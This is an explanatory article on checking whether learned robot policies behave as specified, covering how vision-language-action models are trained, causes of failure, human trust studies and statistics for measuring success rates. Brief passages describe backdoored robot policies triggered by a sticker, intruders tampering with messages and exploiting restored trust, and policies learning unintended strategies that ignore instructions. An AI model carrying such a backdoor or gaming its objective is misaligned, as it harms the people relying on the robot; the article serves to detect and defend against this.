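# Checking that a learning robot behaves as intended, and detecting hacking and unexpected learned behaviour

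## What is a learned robot behaviour, and why can it differ from what was intended?

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction it receives, into actions. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote policies by hand, as rules and equations. A learned policy comes from training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs match recorded examples or earn a high score. Robots with learned policies now fold laundry, make coffee and build boxes, some of them outside the laboratory. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that assembles boxes used for packaging in a factory.

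Nobody wrote down in advance what a learning robot will do, so someone has to check whether its behaviour matches the specification, a statement of intended behaviour precise enough to judge a run against. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. If the behaviour does not match, the operator also needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a worn gripper needs replacing, while a robot under an intruder's control needs to be taken off the network before it moves again.

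### How a policy is learned

Most robot policies are first trained by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's arm movements. Training then adjusts the network to make the person's movements as probable as possible given those images. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a short sequence of actions A at time t, given an observation o. The observation combines the camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions.

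A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a model that has already learned from internet data to connect images with text, then train it further on robot data. Most recent VLA models have three to seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. π0, one of the best known, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data.

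A well-known weakness of imitation learning is that errors compound. A small error leaves the gripper somewhere no demonstrator put it, so the network has no good example for that position and makes a larger error next. Amin and colleagues point out that even without this compounding, an imitator can at best match its demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning tries to get past that limit through practice. In the method of Amin and colleagues, the robot attempts the task, people label how each attempt turned out, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function V, trains on these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, on a scale from −1 up to 0, where 0 means the task is complete. The value function then gives each action an "advantage":

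advantage = rewards over the next N steps + V(observation after those steps) − V(observation now)

An action has a positive advantage if it went better than expected. The policy retrains on all the attempts, good and bad, with an extra input that flags the better actions. The flag later steers the robot towards such actions. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

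The reward here depends on the outcome label, which covers only what somebody thought to include. If the label records only whether the shirt ended up folded, an arm that knocks a glass off the table while folding gets the same reward as one that leaves the glass alone.

### From camera image to motor command

A two-armed kitchen robot whose job is to peel a cucumber can serve as an example. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-billion-parameter vision-language-action (VLA) model from the company Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow the whole process.

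The robot has a camera facing forward and one on each wrist; the mobile versions also have one facing backward. Software shrinks every image to 448 by 448 pixels and can add up to six earlier frames, one second apart. Sensors in the joints supply the current position of the arms. The robot also receives a text prompt that names the task ("peel vegetables") and the current step ("pick up the peeler"). A person or another learned model supplies that step. A separate image generator can also add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

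The prompt also contains a speed of 8,000, a quality of 5 and a statement that the robot makes no mistake. These labels come from the training data, where annotators scored recorded runs from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. The speed is the length of a run in time steps, so 8,000 means 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. Asking for quality 5 steers the policy towards actions like those in the well-scored runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the current run will go well.

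The larger part of the network, with four billion parameters, processes the images and text. A smaller part starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a "chunk" of 50 consecutive joint targets, which cover one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 targets, then switches to a new chunk. A simple controller, of a kind that long predates machine learning, moves the peeler by driving each joint towards its target. The controller pushes harder when the joint is further from its target and damps the motion as the joint arrives.

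No step in this process uses an engineer's rule to define a peeled cucumber or to keep the blade away from a hand. If the robot keeps the blade away, it does so because the demonstrators did.

### Why the code does not show the behaviour

According to *Introducing Helix 02*, by the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, a network of ten million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ that had handled balance and whole-body coordination. The network learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and from practice in simulation, and it now sends commands to the joints a thousand times a second. With patience, an engineer could search the old code to find out why the robot took a short step. Reading the network's code wouldn't explain this, because the code multiplies inputs by stored numbers and is the same whatever the network has learned. Two robots with identical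 code can therefore behave in opposite ways if those numbers differ.

Inspecting the stored numbers does not help much either, since no single number can be read as a rule. Agia (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, calls modern policies black boxes and explains that people therefore cannot easily tell whether a robot is working in conditions that its training covered densely enough for reliable behaviour. Lighting, the position of an object or the wording of an instruction can each cause a policy to fail, in ways its designers may be unable to anticipate.

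Some designs give an operator more to inspect. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model instead of a VLA model to call ready-made skills, such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. An operator could log which skill the model called and whether it worked. The log would show the order of the steps but very little about how the robot chose them.

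The operator usually sees less than the maker. Many VLA models are too large for the computer inside the robot, and Kadam and Parsa list several that run on a remote server or in the cloud, so the policy may not be on the operator's premises. Documentation also varies. NVIDIA describes the later versions of its widely used GR00T model only in release notes, so outsiders cannot check the data and evaluations to the usual standard. An operator in that position has video, logs and results, while the maker also has the parameters, the training data and the test records. Some makers publish their parameters, but this helps less than one might hope, for the reasons above.

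Even a robot's makers do not always know exactly what its training data contains. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say for certain which of their test tasks were new to the model, because the dataset is so large that it may contain related skills under different labels.

### Four causes of a mismatch

A robot can depart from its specification because something broke, because conditions changed, because it learned the wrong lesson or because someone interfered.

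Mechanical and software faults lie in the machine or in the programs around the policy. Large models compute slowly, so many robots carry out one chunk of actions while the model computes the next. Kadam and Parsa describe how the arm can jump when it switches to a new chunk that plans a different motion. Each chunk may be sensible on its own, and the fault is in how the software joins them. A mechanical fault, such as a worn finger pad, can also make a sensible plan fail.

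Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it now operates in. It can sharply reduce a robot's success rate. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, leading models score well above 90%. Kadam and Parsa report that success fell from about 95% to under 30% when testers moved the camera or changed the arm's starting pose. In another test, two well-known models' success rates fell from above 90% to zero after testers moved the objects slightly. These results come from simulations, and newer models on real robots seem to degrade less. Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. At those rates, a robot still fails at least one in five attempts at unfamiliar tasks, for no reason a bystander could see.

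An unintended strategy is a learned way of acting that scored well in training but is not what the designers meant. In Physical Intelligence's data, robots that clear a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A policy can reproduce those demonstrations without using the instruction, because the scene alone predicts the right move. The robot then appears to follow instructions until someone gives an unusual one. Ai and colleagues tested for this by reversing the task, telling the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Their earlier models struggled, and π0.7 did much better. In a similar reversal, carrying food from the microwave to the fridge, π0.7 needed generated pictures of the goal to succeed.

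A strategy that nobody demonstrated can still be a good one. People had taught a small two-armed robot to hold a bag open with one arm and insert a shirt with the other. A larger single-armed robot controlled by π0.7 instead picked up the shirt and placed it in the bag, which suited the robot's longer reach. Novelty alone therefore does not reveal a mismatch, so somebody has to compare the new behaviour with the specification.

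Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a robot's software, policy, messages or sensor readings. Morgan, Herath and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Safety, Trust, Psychosocial, Legal, and Economic Impact of Cyber Attacks*, argue that robot safety has to include defence against malicious attacks as well as engineering faults. For example, if a warehouse robot receives shelf positions over a network, an intruder could shift those positions by a few centimetres. The policy would work exactly as it did in training, but the robot would miss every box. A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour is part of the policy itself and stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a particular sticker on a box, so the robot can pass every ordinary test before then.

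Different causes of a robot's behaviour can look the same from outside. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. The gripper closes without securing the cup. They write that this event "records an outcome, not its cause". The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may not suit the cup, or the movement may have come too late.

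Gao and colleagues give only innocent explanations, but the same failure could have other causes. A failing camera cable could have made the estimate stale. The cup could be wider than any in the training data. The policy could have learned to close the gripper where cups usually stood in the demonstrations, whatever the camera shows. An intruder could have delayed a message, or a mark on the cup could have triggered a backdoor. All of these would look the same on video, with the gripper closing on air. Gao and colleagues conclude that telling the explanations apart requires evidence from the components involved, which an operator often lacks.

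### Good runs, bad runs and alarms

The specification has to define a bad run before anyone can count them. Gao and colleagues note that successful washing motions do not establish that the cup is clean; cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. The choice of criterion also changes the measured result. When π0.7 folded shirts on a robot that had no folding data, Ai and colleagues measured 85.6% average progress through the task but an 80% success rate. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids succeeded in 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, under a rule that counted only complete tasks. A more lenient rule would have produced a higher rate.

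Many methods for catching bad runs rely on a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm. Its detection rate is the share of bad runs that trigger an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of good runs that do. Suppose a robot makes 200 runs, 20 of them bad, and the monitor raises an alarm on 18 of the bad runs and 9 of the good ones. Its detection rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its false alarm rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%.

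Neither number means much without the other, because a monitor that sounds an alarm on every run catches every failure but is useless. Timing also matters. Under the definitions Agia uses, an alarm at any point in a failed run counts as a detection, even if it comes after the plate has hit the floor, so Agia also measures how early the first alarm arrives.

These rates describe machines, so people's attitudes to them need separate terms. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot, and acceptance is their willingness to have and use it. Trustworthiness is how reliable the robot actually is, regardless of how people feel about it. Morgan and colleagues hold that trust strongly affects whether people adopt robots and keep using them, and that an error or accident can substantially reduce their willingness to do so.

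## Does people's trust in a robot show whether it behaves as intended?

People's trust in a robot can be measured early, but it doesn't reliably show whether the robot behaves as intended. A factory manager can ask workers about a new robot on its first afternoon, long before it has made enough runs for anyone to estimate its failure rate. In experiments, trust often falls after failures that people see and care about. But some faults leave trust unchanged, and it also depends on the robot's voice, the excuses it gives and the sign on its front.

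### How researchers measure trust and acceptance

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure trust. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI (HRI stands for human-robot interaction) asks what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, responsible, friendly, incompetent and so on. It has a 40-item version and a 14-item version, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of such questionnaires, notes that the paper introducing the scale doesn't define trust. A robot can also gain points on the longer version by being pleasant, so a score of 77 doesn't mean that people expect 77 good runs in 100.

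Another questionnaire, the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, has 16 items and scores a robot's perceived reliability separately from its perceived capability. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), the developers checked that people answer related items consistently. They reported no test of validity, meaning whether the questionnaire measures trust. Such a test could check whether the scores predict what people do.

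*Assessing acceptance of assistive social agent technology by older adults* (2010) introduced the Almere model of acceptance, which adapts a general theory of why people take up new technology. The model explains an older person's intention to use a robot by how useful and easy to use the robot seems, together with variables about social interaction. Even perceived usefulness, the variable closest to performance, is only the person's perception of the robot.

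Other researchers watch what people do. In *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance*, Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues (2015) asked 56 adults questions such as which of two objects was heavier, then had a humanoid robot called iCub give its answer. They counted how often people switched to the robot's answer. People switched more often on factual questions, like weight, than on social ones, like which item suited an occasion. Gaudiello and colleagues argue that a questionnaire makes people reflect, which can hide their spontaneous reactions, and they cite earlier work in which behavioural and questionnaire measures often correlated weakly. Behaviour is ambiguous too, since someone who holds a door for a robot may trust it or may just be polite.

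### Calibrated trust

Trust is useful to the extent that it matches what the robot can do. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, call a match calibrated trust. When trust exceeds the robot's capabilities they call it overtrust, and when it falls short they call it distrust. Crossing people's trust with the robot's trustworthiness gives four combinations:

| | The robot deserves reliance | The robot does not deserve reliance |
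|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Calibrated trust: they use it and benefit | Overtrust: they stop checking, and its failures catch them out |
| People do not trust it | Distrust: they switch off a machine that would have helped | Calibrated caution: they watch it closely or refuse to use it |

Ullrich and colleagues give an example of distrust from the 1980s, when some paper mill operators would not rely on automatic controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Their example of overtrust is an Airbus crew who had relied on the autopilot so heavily that they could not fly by hand when they needed to, and the aircraft crashed.

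An operator can use a trust score to find the row of the table, but has to measure the robot to find the column. The column can also change with the task, since the same robot may deserve reliance when it folds towels but not when it carries hot soup.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) therefore recommends that designers aim for trust that matches the robot's abilities, rather than as much trust as possible. A robot can reduce overtrust by showing when it may fail, and reduce distrust by demonstrating what it can do. The paper proposes structured first sessions in which new users experience the robot's limits before they use it unsupervised.

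### Trust can change while performance stays the same

Speech seems to help a robot keep people's trust. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022) showed people online videos of a humanoid robot. The robot turned its head towards an object presented to it in the fault-free version, and in a random direction in the faulty version. People rated their trust on the 14-item scale twice, first from a photograph and again after the video.

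In the first experiment, with 110 people, the robot also recited facts about the object in a recorded voice, without mentioning the fault. People's trust in the faulty and fault-free versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.179, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect). The second experiment, with 117 other people, left out the speech, and people trusted the faulty robot less than the fault-free one (p < 0.05). People rated the faulty robot that talked as more intelligent, at 3.9 out of 5, than the silent robot that looked in the right place, at 3.3.

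The two experiments differed in more than speech. The first group heard that the robot was for classrooms and that the researchers were comparing voices, which may have drawn their attention away from the head. Also, one significant result and one non-significant result do not establish that speech made the difference. Krantz and colleagues planned a follow-up to test whether the cover story mattered.

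*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that people who worked on a task with a robot trusted it more when it had a responsive style of interaction, but task accuracy was not clearly higher. Fourteen people had the responsive robot and ten had a control version. The responsive robot scored 77 on the Trust Perception Scale and the control scored 59. Task accuracy was 66% and 60% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference in accuracy. These results exclude five sessions in which communication broke down badly.

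A robot's excuse can also restore trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students went on simulated military missions in a computer game. Half followed a virtual robot and half followed a virtual human soldier. The guide was supposed to detect explosives, but on each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The guide then said either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had deliberately chosen the quickest route.

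Ratings of the robot's ability fell from 4.1 out of 5 to 2.4 after the explosion, then rose to 2.9 after the sensor excuse. Ratings of its benevolence, meaning its concern for the person's interests, fell from 3.7 to 3.2, then rose to 3.8. On the missions where the robot said it had chosen speed over safety, its benevolence rating dropped further, from 3.3 to 2.7. Ratings of the human guide changed in much the same way. The students gave their final ratings before they knew whether the guide's next instruction was sound, so no new success can explain why ratings recovered. According to the robot, its sensor was still too weak to find the explosives.

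### Trust can miss a fault, or find one that isn't there

In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017), people built a toy race car under time pressure with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot. Baxter either worked correctly, failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions, or made both mistakes. Among the 18 people in the analysis, the faults had no significant effect on ratings of the robot's trustworthiness or competence.

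Eight of those people had a faulty robot and ten had a fault-free one, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Baxter also apologised for its mistakes, which may have lessened their effect. Five people who worked with the fault-free robot said they had noticed a fault, and one person who received wrong instructions noticed nothing.

In an experiment in Berlin, trust followed an even odder pattern, falling while the robot made no errors and rising after it made some. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares a robot arm was moving towards. For 28 of them, a screen on the robot showed eyes or arrows that pointed to the target in advance. The first block had twelve trials without errors. In two of the second block's fourteen trials,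 the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square. The third block again had no errors.

Trust fell after the first block (p = 0.018), rose after the block with the errors (p = 0.008) and rose again after the third (p = 0.003). People seem to have been judging the arm's movement rather than the errors. Only 9 of the 28 participants noticed the misleading eyes or arrows, while 11 thought the arm itself was faulty because it did not travel in a straight line. The curved path was a result of how its joints work, but one participant suggested that the robot was "faking" a move towards the wrong square. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch think that people lost trust because the movement looked wrong and regained it as they got used to it.

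An operator who had only the trust scores would have looked for a problem in the first block and relaxed during the second.

### When trust does follow reliability

A good counterargument to these experiments is that reliability is the dominant influence on trust, as *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) claims. The paper cites a 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues in which, within about 20 interactions, people adjusted their trust to the reliability they observed. How accurately they did so depended on how clear the feedback was.

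Other studies support the reply. In an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire that inspired the race-car study, people who met a faulty home robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy than people who met a working one. *Is it personal?* describes three experiments in which a total of 132 people sorted laundry with a robot. In two of them, failures designed to be personally relevant to the participant reduced trust compared with a session without failures. In the third, making the failures personal had no effect.

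Differences in feedback explain much of the disagreement. Most people in Berlin never saw the errors, and it made no difference to the talking robot's viewers where its head turned. A person who watches a robot put their clothes in the wrong pile gets much clearer feedback that it has made a mistake.

Even with clear feedback, trust matches reliability only roughly. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* also cites a 2017 study by Yang and colleagues in which trust changed sharply when reliability was around 70–80%, rather than rising steadily with it. If trust levels off above that range, a trust score can't distinguish a robot that fails once in ten runs from one that fails once in a hundred. Twenty interactions are also too few to reliably expose a rare failure, because a robot that fails once in a hundred runs has an 82% chance of completing 20 without a mistake.

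In the Hertfordshire experiment, low ratings did not always make people cautious. According to Sarkar and colleagues' account, more than half of the participants still did strange things when the robot asked, such as pouring orange juice over a plant.

### How good runs produce overtrust

People can learn correctly from everything they have seen and still trust a robot too much. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, with videos and facts that most enjoyed, and a dull drive to a village where they could check by phone whether the cat had eaten. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed on three days in a row, and the cat could survive only two and a half days without food.

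Trust started at 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose to 7.2 after the first week and 7.8 after the third, then fell to 3.4 after the failures. Checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. By the end, 58.2% of participants had lost the cat.

Seeing the robot fail beforehand made little lasting difference. Before the safari began, some participants watched a video of the robot botching a meal, while others watched it succeed. The first group started with a trust of 3.5 and the second with 6.5. After one good week, their scores were 6.8 and 7.6, and the video made no significant difference to the number of checks or the cat's survival. This is a problem for the proposal to teach users a robot's limits in their first sessions, because a few good days may undo the lesson.

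The cat was imaginary, and boredom may explain some of the skipped checks. Ullrich and colleagues accept that using a system is only a proxy for trusting it.

In *Piggybacking Robots*, a field study at Harvard University, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two student dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers follow them in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people on their own did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in.

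In 15 of the study's 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, but people still helped it in 13 of those trials. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents may have assumed somebody else would deal with the danger.

Participants in the study also rated their trust in autonomous systems in general from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated with helping the robot at 0.38, which means they account for about 15% of the variation in helping (0.38 squared). Ratings of trust in this particular robot might have accounted for more. But some of the remaining variation had little to do with trust, as with the student who admitted letting the robot in just to share the video.

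### What happens to trust during an attack

A hacked robot may just look like one that is working badly. *Simulated robotic device malfunctions resembling malicious cyberattacks* (Abd, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments on how people react to such a robot.

In the first, ten able-bodied people used muscle signals from their forearms to control a prosthetic hand mounted on a robot arm. An inflatable armband let them feel what the hand was gripping. Each person tried to move a bottle ten times and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after every attempt. In some attempts the researchers swapped the muscle signals, so that bending the wrist did what straightening it normally does. In the worst of these they also switched off the armband. Abd and colleagues argue that such a swap would almost never happen by accident, so a real case would suggest an attack.

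The first attempt was normal, the next three simulated an attack, and three normal ones followed. Average trust fell during the simulated attack and returned to roughly its original level over the normal attempts. It fell again after two more bad attempts and recovered on the final normal one. The ratings usually distinguished normal operation from the worst mode, but rarely distinguished swapped signals alone from swapped signals with no sense of touch, even though the latter disabled more of the system.

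In the second experiment, 20 people took water bottles from a Baxter robot, which sometimes moved slowly, delivered to the wrong place or dropped the bottle. All three problems could be attacks under the classification of Abd and colleagues, but the significant falls in trust they report came when the robot dropped bottles. Satisfaction ratings were more sensitive to the other two problems. In the second half, two groups of ten participants went through different sequences of good and bad deliveries, and trust in both groups ended close to where it began.

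Abd and colleagues present the recovery in trust as good news, because many amputees give up on prostheses that work badly. It is less welcome for security, because an intruder could let the robot work normally again after an attack while keeping access to it, and the same good runs would rebuild people's trust. In the study, the researchers had actually restored the device. Participants also did not rate whether they suspected interference, so a low score could mean anything from a suspected attack to annoyance at a clumsy machine.

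An attack can also succeed because people trust the robot. An intruder who takes over a familiar robot benefits from the reputation it earned over months of good work and from the owner's habit of no longer checking it. The robot's appearance can help the intruder too. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, even those it had earlier led along an obviously roundabout route. Several of them mentioned its illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT". A sign or company logo doesn't show who controls the robot. If an intruder also controls the robot's voice, any reassuring explanation after a failure comes from the intruder.

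### What an operator can do with trust scores

Trust scores are best used to learn about the people around a robot, not to predict whether it will succeed. Suppose that warehouse staff rate their trust in a robot at 90 out of 100, but its logs show that it fails one run in five. This suggests that staff may be checking it too little. If they rate their trust at 30 and the robot almost never fails, they may be avoiding a machine that could help them. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends this kind of comparison between users' beliefs about a robot's limits and measurements of those limits. It also recommends evidence from behaviour over evidence from attitudes, and repeated interaction over a single session. An operator could follow this advice by asking staff where they expect the robot to fail, testing it in those situations and recording how often staff check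 its work.

A sudden fall in trust is also a reason to check the logs, because people in the room may notice things that the robot's sensors don't record. The operator should expect false alarms, like the complaints in Berlin about an arm that was moving correctly.

High trust is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. It cannot show that a robot meets its specification, and it is a poor way to compare two robots if only one of them talks. It cannot confirm a repair either, because people's trust recovers when the visible problem goes away, even if the cause remains. If a robot has a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared, people have nothing to notice and would trust the robot just as much as they would without the backdoor.

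## How can an operator measure how often a robot does what was intended?

An operator can watch a sample of the robot's runs, compare each one with the specification and count the mismatches. The result can be badly misleading if the sample is small, and even a large sample can mislead if it doesn't resemble the robot's real work.

### The behaviour error matrix

People who test classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) usually present the results in an error matrix. Each row is a true category, each column is an answer the program gave, and each cell shows how often that combination occurred. An operator can use the same table for behaviour, with rows for what the specification called for and columns for what the robot did.

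Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has to yield to people about to cross its path. An observer watches 200 encounters. The specification required the robot to yield in 40 of them, and it did in 34. It also yielded in 8 of the other 160.

| | Robot yielded | Robot did not yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification called for yielding | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Specification did not call for yielding | 8 | 152 | 160 |

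The robot did the right thing in 186 of the 200 encounters, so its accuracy is 93%. But it missed 6 of the 40 required yields, or 15%. A robot that never yielded would still be 80% accurate, because 160 of the 200 encounters didn't require yielding.

Overall accuracy also changes with the surroundings. The robot misses 15% of required yields and yields needlessly in 5% of the other encounters. If it keeps those error rates on a crowded ward where half of all encounters call for yielding, its accuracy falls to 90%. On a quiet ward where only one encounter in 20 calls for yielding, its accuracy rises to 94.5%, although the robot is no better at yielding. Reporting the error rate for each row is therefore safer. It also lets the operator weigh the two mistakes differently, since a missed yield may injure somebody and a needless one wastes a few seconds.

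Seeing what the robot did can bias the decision about which row an encounter belongs in. To avoid this, one person could watch the video up to the start of each encounter and fill in the row, while another watches the rest and fills in the column. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, describes a test protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues with similar safeguards. One person writes down the success criteria before the first run, and another scores the results. If the test compares two policies, they take turns in the same session, and the testers don't know which one is running.

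### Confidence intervals

Suppose a robot succeeds in 38 of 50 trials, or 76%. Another 50 trials would probably give a slightly different figure, even if nothing about the robot had changed. A confidence interval shows how far the true success rate could plausibly be from the measured one. Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval, which for s successes in n trials is:

(2s + z² ± z × √(4s(n − s)/n + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

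For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 38 successes in 50 trials, the part before the ± sign is 76 + 3.84 = 79.84. The part after it is 1.96 × √(36.48 + 3.84), or about 12.4, and the denominator is 107.7. The interval runs from about 63% to 86%. If many operators each ran 50 trials and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For the delivery robot, the interval for overall accuracy runs from 89% to 96%. Missed yields matter most, but their interval is much wider, from 7% to 29%, because only 40 encounters called for yielding. The operator could narrow it by asking staff to step in front of the robot more often during the test.

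When every trial has the same result, a simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, but the Wilson interval still gives a range for the true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists this range as 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten trials, and 0% to 28% for no successes. Gao and colleagues, who use a slightly different method, report that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 83.2%.

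Ten is nevertheless the most common number of trials in Abuelsamen's survey, used in 16 of the 39 papers that gave a number of real trials for each task or condition. Another 19 papers reported experiments on a real robot but not the number of trials. In *RoboLab*, a set of 120 simulated tasks for robots trained on real-world data, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) warn that ten trials give an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and they recommend at least 100 trials per task. Abuelsamen also arrives at 100 by calculating how many trials reduce the uncertainty to 10 points.

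Someone who reads "95% success" in a robot maker's brochure should ask how many trials the figure is based on. If the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 76% to 99%, compared with 91% to 97% for 190 of 200.

### Comparing two policies

Operators often need to know whether one policy is better than another, for example before they install an update. Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one, because chance affects both results.

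Suppose the old policy succeeds in 12 of 20 trials (60%) and the new one in 14 of 20 (70%). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 15 percentage points. The observed difference of 10 points is smaller than that, so it could easily be noise.

Researchers usually want at most a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet both conditions, the true gap between two policies' success rates has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one therefore takes 2.8² × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.1², or about 353 trials per policy. The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of trials, and telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 per policy.

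The operator can reduce these numbers by testing in matched pairs, where both policies start from the same arrangement of objects. Testers can reproduce the arrangement by laying a photograph of the first set-up over the live camera image. Only pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help to tell the policies apart. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap if the outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. By the same formula, a 10-point gap takes about 234 pairs. The 30% is an assumption, since the papers in the survey don't report how often outcomes differ.

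### Showing that a violation is rare

If an operator observes no serious violations, such as the robot hitting a person, this gives only an upper limit on the violation rate.

If a robot violates a rule in a fraction p of trials, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the operator can find the value of p that makes this probability 5% and rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For small p, that value is about 3/n. So 300 clean trials show that the rate is probably below 1%, and about 3,000 show that it is probably below 1 in 1,000.

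If one violation occurs, the operator needs about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to show that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000.

At a minute each, 3,000 trials take 50 hours. Abuelsamen reports that AutoEval, an automated test station for a robot arm, resets its own scenes and ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take about three and a half days. The delivery robot's test would take longer, because an encounter only counts if the robot could have broken the rule. If one encounter in five requires the robot to yield, the operator needs 15,000 encounters to get 3,000 that count.

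### Stopping a test early

Checking results as they come in and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead saves time, but it makes an ordinary statistical test unreliable. Suppose two policies are equally good, and the operator compares them after 20 trials, then 30, then 40. Each check gives a lucky streak another chance to look like a real difference, so the risk of a false conclusion rises above the intended 5%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed this in simulation with a widely used test for comparing success rates.

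A sequential test called STEP lets an operator check the results repeatedly. The operator first chooses a maximum number of trials, say 50 per policy, and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion, say 5%. A computer then spreads that risk evenly over the trials, so that it grows by at most 0.1 percentage points with each one. The computer also chooses which combinations of running totals will end the test, including as many as this limit permits. All of this happens before the first trial, so during the test the operator only has to look up the current totals to find out whether to stop.

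In one comparison, a two-armed robot folded a towel using an early and a later version of the same policy. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92% of 50. STEP would have ended the comparison after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the chosen maximum. In another comparison, the robot cleaned up a spill. It succeeded 80% of the time with a towel and mug like those in its training data and 28% of the time with unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed only 8 to 13 trials of each. An operator could use the same approach to check whether a robot does worse on site than it did in the maker's laboratory.

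Sequential tests save few trials when two policies have similar success rates. Snyder and colleagues also had a robot put a carrot on a plate. With 100 trials each, they could not distinguish success rates of 59% and 68%, or of 68% and 76%. They estimate that either comparison would need a budget of about 500 trials. A test that ends without a decision does not show that the two policies are equally good.

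Graded scores can speed things up. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test called N-SCORE for trials that earn a score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task's steps that the robot completed. The test keeps a running measure of the evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each policy has had one more trial, X changes as follows:

new X = old X × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

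The number ξ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a single result counts, and the method sets it before each trial using earlier results. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 against the old one's 0.4, X is multiplied by 1.2, or by 0.8 if the scores are reversed. The operator stops and declares the new policy better if X reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the accepted risk of 5%. If the new policy is no better, X does not tend to grow, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of X ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks.

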